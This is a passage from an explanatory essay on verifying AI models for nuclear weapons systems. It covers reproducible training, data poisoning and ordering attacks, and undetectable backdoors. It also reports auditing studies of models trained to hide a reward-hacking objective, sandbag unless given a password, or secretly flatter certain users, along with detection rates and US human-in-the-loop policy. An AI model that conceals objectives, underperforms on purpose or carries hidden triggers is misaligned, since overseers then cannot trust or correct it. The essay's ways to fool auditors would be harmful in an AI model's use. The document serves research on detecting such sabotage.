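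Srivastava and colleagues achieved this across their three GPU types. The trainer calculates with more digits than the weights will keep and then rounds, which removes most discrepancies. Occasionally the two machines' results still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the trainer records which way it rounded results close to a boundary, and the auditor copies those choices. If the auditor's final weights still differ, the two sides compare fingerprints of the weights at the halfway point of the run, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. In a run of a million steps, about 20 comparisons are enough to find the step where the weights first differed.

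The method exactly reproduced the full training of ResNet-50, an image recogniser with 23 million weights, and the fine-tuning of a language model with 117 million. A launcher recogniser might use a network of about ResNet-50's size. *Hawkeye* reduces the burden on the trainer by reproducing the exact matrix multiplications of NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. The checker only needs to know which GPU the trainer used.

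*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) went further and fixed every source of variation in advance. Every machine adds numbers in the same order and rounds at the same points. Apple's chips treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so all the other chips have to as well. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, and the order of the training text doesn't depend on how many machines share the work.

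The result is a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Anyone can replay any step of its pretraining on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and get exactly the same bits. The team published the training text and a copy of the model from every 100 steps. No single ordinary computer could replay the whole run, so they propose that many volunteers each certify a few steps. They work for Gensyn, whose business depends on trusting training done on strangers' computers, so they have a commercial interest in the method, but outsiders can test the claim.

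Replaying only some of the training steps takes less compute, but the chance of catching sabotage depends on how it was done. Suppose a saboteur adds 250 poisoned documents that don't appear in the declared dataset, each in a different step. Verifiers who replay a random 1% of the steps have a 92% chance of hitting at least one. If the saboteur instead edits the weights once, between two steps, they have a 1% chance of catching it. For a model near a nuclear weapon, verifiers should replay every step.

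In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combine fast fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional replays, and report little extra work for the trainer on models of 100 million to 2 billion weights. Verifiers can also ask whether the run used a particular example. A programme that had suspended a labeller could use this to confirm that it had retrained the network without his labels.

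With cryptography, the trainer can prove mathematically that he performed the declared calculation, so nobody has to replay it. These proofs are extremely slow to produce. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that needed 22 minutes for one training step on 16 inputs to an image network. At that rate, a single pass through the 10 million launcher photographs would take about 26 years. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking outsourced training, still describes such proofs as computationally demanding and hard to use at scale.

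A full rebuild therefore needs at least as much computing as the original training. That is practical for a small recogniser but hardly for a large commercial language model, whose maker would also have to hand over its training text. A programme that starts from such a model can realistically repeat only its own fine-tuning.

### What a perfect match misses

Suppose *f* is the training procedure, *D* the data and *s* the settings, including the seed. If the verifiers' weights match the developer's, they have shown that

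*w* = *f*(*D*, *s*).

This rules out swapped weights, undeclared data and tampering during the run, but it doesn't show whether *D* is clean. If the declared dataset contains 250 poisoned documents, both models learn the planted function and match perfectly. They would also match if a curator had balanced the photographs from one border region, or if a guideline had made every labeller mark covered launchers as ordinary trucks. Donaghy and colleagues say their final fingerprint proves the model was trained exactly as declared. That is right once auditors have covered every step, but a saboteur can declare poisoned data.

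A compiler can pass Wheeler's test and still have malicious source code, but verifiers can read that code. For a neural network, they have to check the training data, which nobody can read in full and which may look innocent even in the parts they do read.

A saboteur may not need bad data to plant a hidden trigger in a model. In 2021 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed, in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, that controlling the order of the training examples can be enough. A rule that derives the order from a random seed removes most of that control, but a saboteur could still try many seeds and keep the one that worked best. Verifiers can prevent this with almost no extra work by choosing the seed themselves after the developer has frozen the dataset.

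### Can auditors find a hidden objective?

To establish "nothing else", verifiers therefore have to examine the finished network. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for a large class of networks, a trainer can plant a backdoor that no inspection of the weights, however thorough, can reliably detect.

Most saboteurs would use cruder methods, and several groups have tested whether auditors can detect them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers and conceal this. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies,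 did not.

The successful teams had roughly the same access as NSCCA verifiers, who receive the source code and any other data they need. The team that failed was more like a military buyer testing a supplier's model through prompts. Only one team was in that position, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but it supports making access to weights and data a condition of purchase.

The exercise was easier than real verification in two ways. The auditors had good reason to expect a problem, since nobody runs an auditing game on an ordinary model, whereas nearly all the software that NSCCA teams check is presumably free of sabotage. The training data also included documents that described the scoring flaws, so a team that searched the data could find the explanation in plain English, which a hostile curator would not leave there. Blinding also works differently in an NSCCA, where verifiers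 hide their methods from the developer too. Without that secrecy, a model's developers can train it against the auditors' known techniques.

The UK AI Security Institute made the game harder by including models that weren't hiding anything. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest over models that hide their abilities during tests. One team of three or four people trained five models. Two performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three hid no abilities. The team could also add harmless oddities, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team of similar size had to identify the models that were hiding abilities.

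After 160 hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two dishonest models and accused all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Guessing would have done better on average. Results from one team can't establish a general detection rate, but they show how easily harmless oddities can mislead capable people. A saboteur could deliberately scatter such oddities through a model, and verifiers would then face the same problem as the guards at Y-12, who had stopped responding to alarms.

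Training a dishonest model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full ability on that test every time. The training sometimes improved honest models too, so it was better at removing deliberate failure than at detecting it. Auditors also had to know which task the model was failing on purpose, because training on other tasks didn't help. The training also changes the model's weights, so the programme would have to verify the new model from the beginning.

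### Detection rates in 2026

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game many times. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, in copies of a language model with 70 billion weights. They made four versions for each behaviour, varying how they planted it and how they trained the model to deny it. The agent investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

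| Tools and models | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, all models | 35.5% |
| Chat plus the best extra tool, all models | 58.0% |
| Best extra tool, easiest group of models | 86.6% |
| Average over all tools, hardest group of models | 22.2% |

The best tool used another model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the network's internals did worse than the best prompt-only tools. On one group of models, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into recognisable features raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from one run in 16 to eight in 16. For a different behaviour, the same tool displayed features that clearly indicated the answer, but the agent ignored them.

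In the planted behaviour most like a hidden trigger, a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this by chatting with the model. When a tool made the models write the user's side of the conversation, they wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Training had left a detectable trace of the trigger condition in these models. Nobody knows whether a recogniser trained on photographs would contain a comparable trace.

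Passing such an audit is only weak evidence that a model contains no planted function. If an audit with the best tool finds 58% of planted functions and never raises a false alarm, then by Bayes' rule a model that passes has 0.42 times its earlier odds of containing one, so odds of 1 in 1,000 fall to about 1 in 2,400. Passing the strict polygraph in the National Research Council's example reduced the odds of being a spy by a larger factor. At the detection rate for the hardest models, the odds fall only to about 1 in 1,300.

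Those figures could be too pessimistic for a weapon programme, because the agent ran on a small model, and people with more time and access to the training data might do better. They could also be too optimistic. Every model in the benchmark contained a planted behaviour, so the experiment didn't measure how often the agent would flag a clean model. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that behaviour planted by narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than behaviour a model acquires in other ways.

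Other researchers try to find the trigger instead of the behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that produces text similar to a model's trigger. One model repeated a hateful phrase after a specially marked form of the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the behaviour. On another model, whose trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play in archaic language. A verifier could follow up these leads, but they don't prove that anyone planted a function.

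Another option is to monitor the model for triggers while it is in use. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) scores detectors on the same scale as the polygraph's accuracy index, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a simple trigger, every detector tested scored above 0.94 once the model had learned the behaviour well. With a trigger that depended on context, two established detectors did little better than guessing, while the paper's own method was almost perfect. That method has yet to be tested against attackers who have studied it. Even a detector that scored 0.99 would raise mostly false alarms if triggers were as rare in service as expected.

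### Exclude models, or let them advise?

Some engineers conclude that nobody should use such systems in nuclear command, the network that brings warnings to the President and carries orders to the forces. Leveson would rely on simple hardware, and argues that AI can't be made trustworthy now or in the foreseeable future, even with better methods of analysis. Models have improved enormously since she wrote this in 2019, but she doubted whether anyone could verify that they were trustworthy. An audit that finds 58% of planted behaviours still falls far short of the assurance engineers would want for a prearm signal.

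She also doubts that having a person in charge is enough. In one of her examples, a Navy pilot on a ferry flight practised aiming at the aircraft ahead and fired a dummy missile, as instructed. The software was designed to substitute a different missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead. Nothing had broken and the pilot had made no mistake, but he didn't know what the software would do with his command.

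Others accept models as advisers. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, argued in 2024 that AI could help commanders handle information faster but must never make the decision. The most defensible version of this position adds independent sensors. American early warning already uses satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missile, and officers check whether the two agree. The Air Force applies similar reasoning to navigation, exempting a component from even the lighter NSATE check if the weapon system combines it with an independent source.

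Simple hardware has caused false alarms too, and this is the hardest case for Leveson's side. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show a large Soviet missile attack. Officers rejected the warning because the satellites and radars showed nothing. Advocates of advisory models can argue that a tool that helped officers recognise a false alarm a few minutes sooner would make nuclear war less likely, and that a ban would lose this benefit. A ban would also be hard to enforce, since analysts who use AI to sort photographs or summarise reports influence what the President hears without using the command system.

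Supporters of a ban can reply that an advisory model weakens the safeguards meant to contain it. An officer with ten minutes to decide can't recheck the photographs behind the model's summary. If the model has been right in every exercise for five years, he will have little reason to doubt it, and a planted function could stay inactive until a real decision. Independent sensors don't help if one network interprets both of them. The Air Force's navigation rules support this objection, because the combining software will most likely need an NSCCA, which a network could not pass today.

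The objection is strong against a model that merges all the evidence into one assessment, but much weaker against a model that reads a single sensor. In the single-sensor case, officers can see the original image and receive a second sensor's data by a separate route. A function planted in the model could still mislead them, but they would also have evidence contradicting it.

### American policy

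US policy leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans but allows AI to support it. The Pentagon's *Nuclear Posture Review* of October 2022 promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out the President's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. A White House framework of October 2024 barred national security agencies from using AI to remove that human. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China jointly affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

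Congress put a version of this into law the following month. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 states that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a President's decision on nuclear weapons requires positive human action. Unlike a posture review or a White House framework, which a new administration can replace, the statute stands until Congress changes it. But it is a statement of policy, with no penalty and no test that a model must pass.

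Unlike the statute, the 2022 review covered informing the President as well as carrying out his orders. It didn't define which actions are "critical to informing" him, so a model that sets the order in which an analyst sees satellite photographs might or might not be covered.
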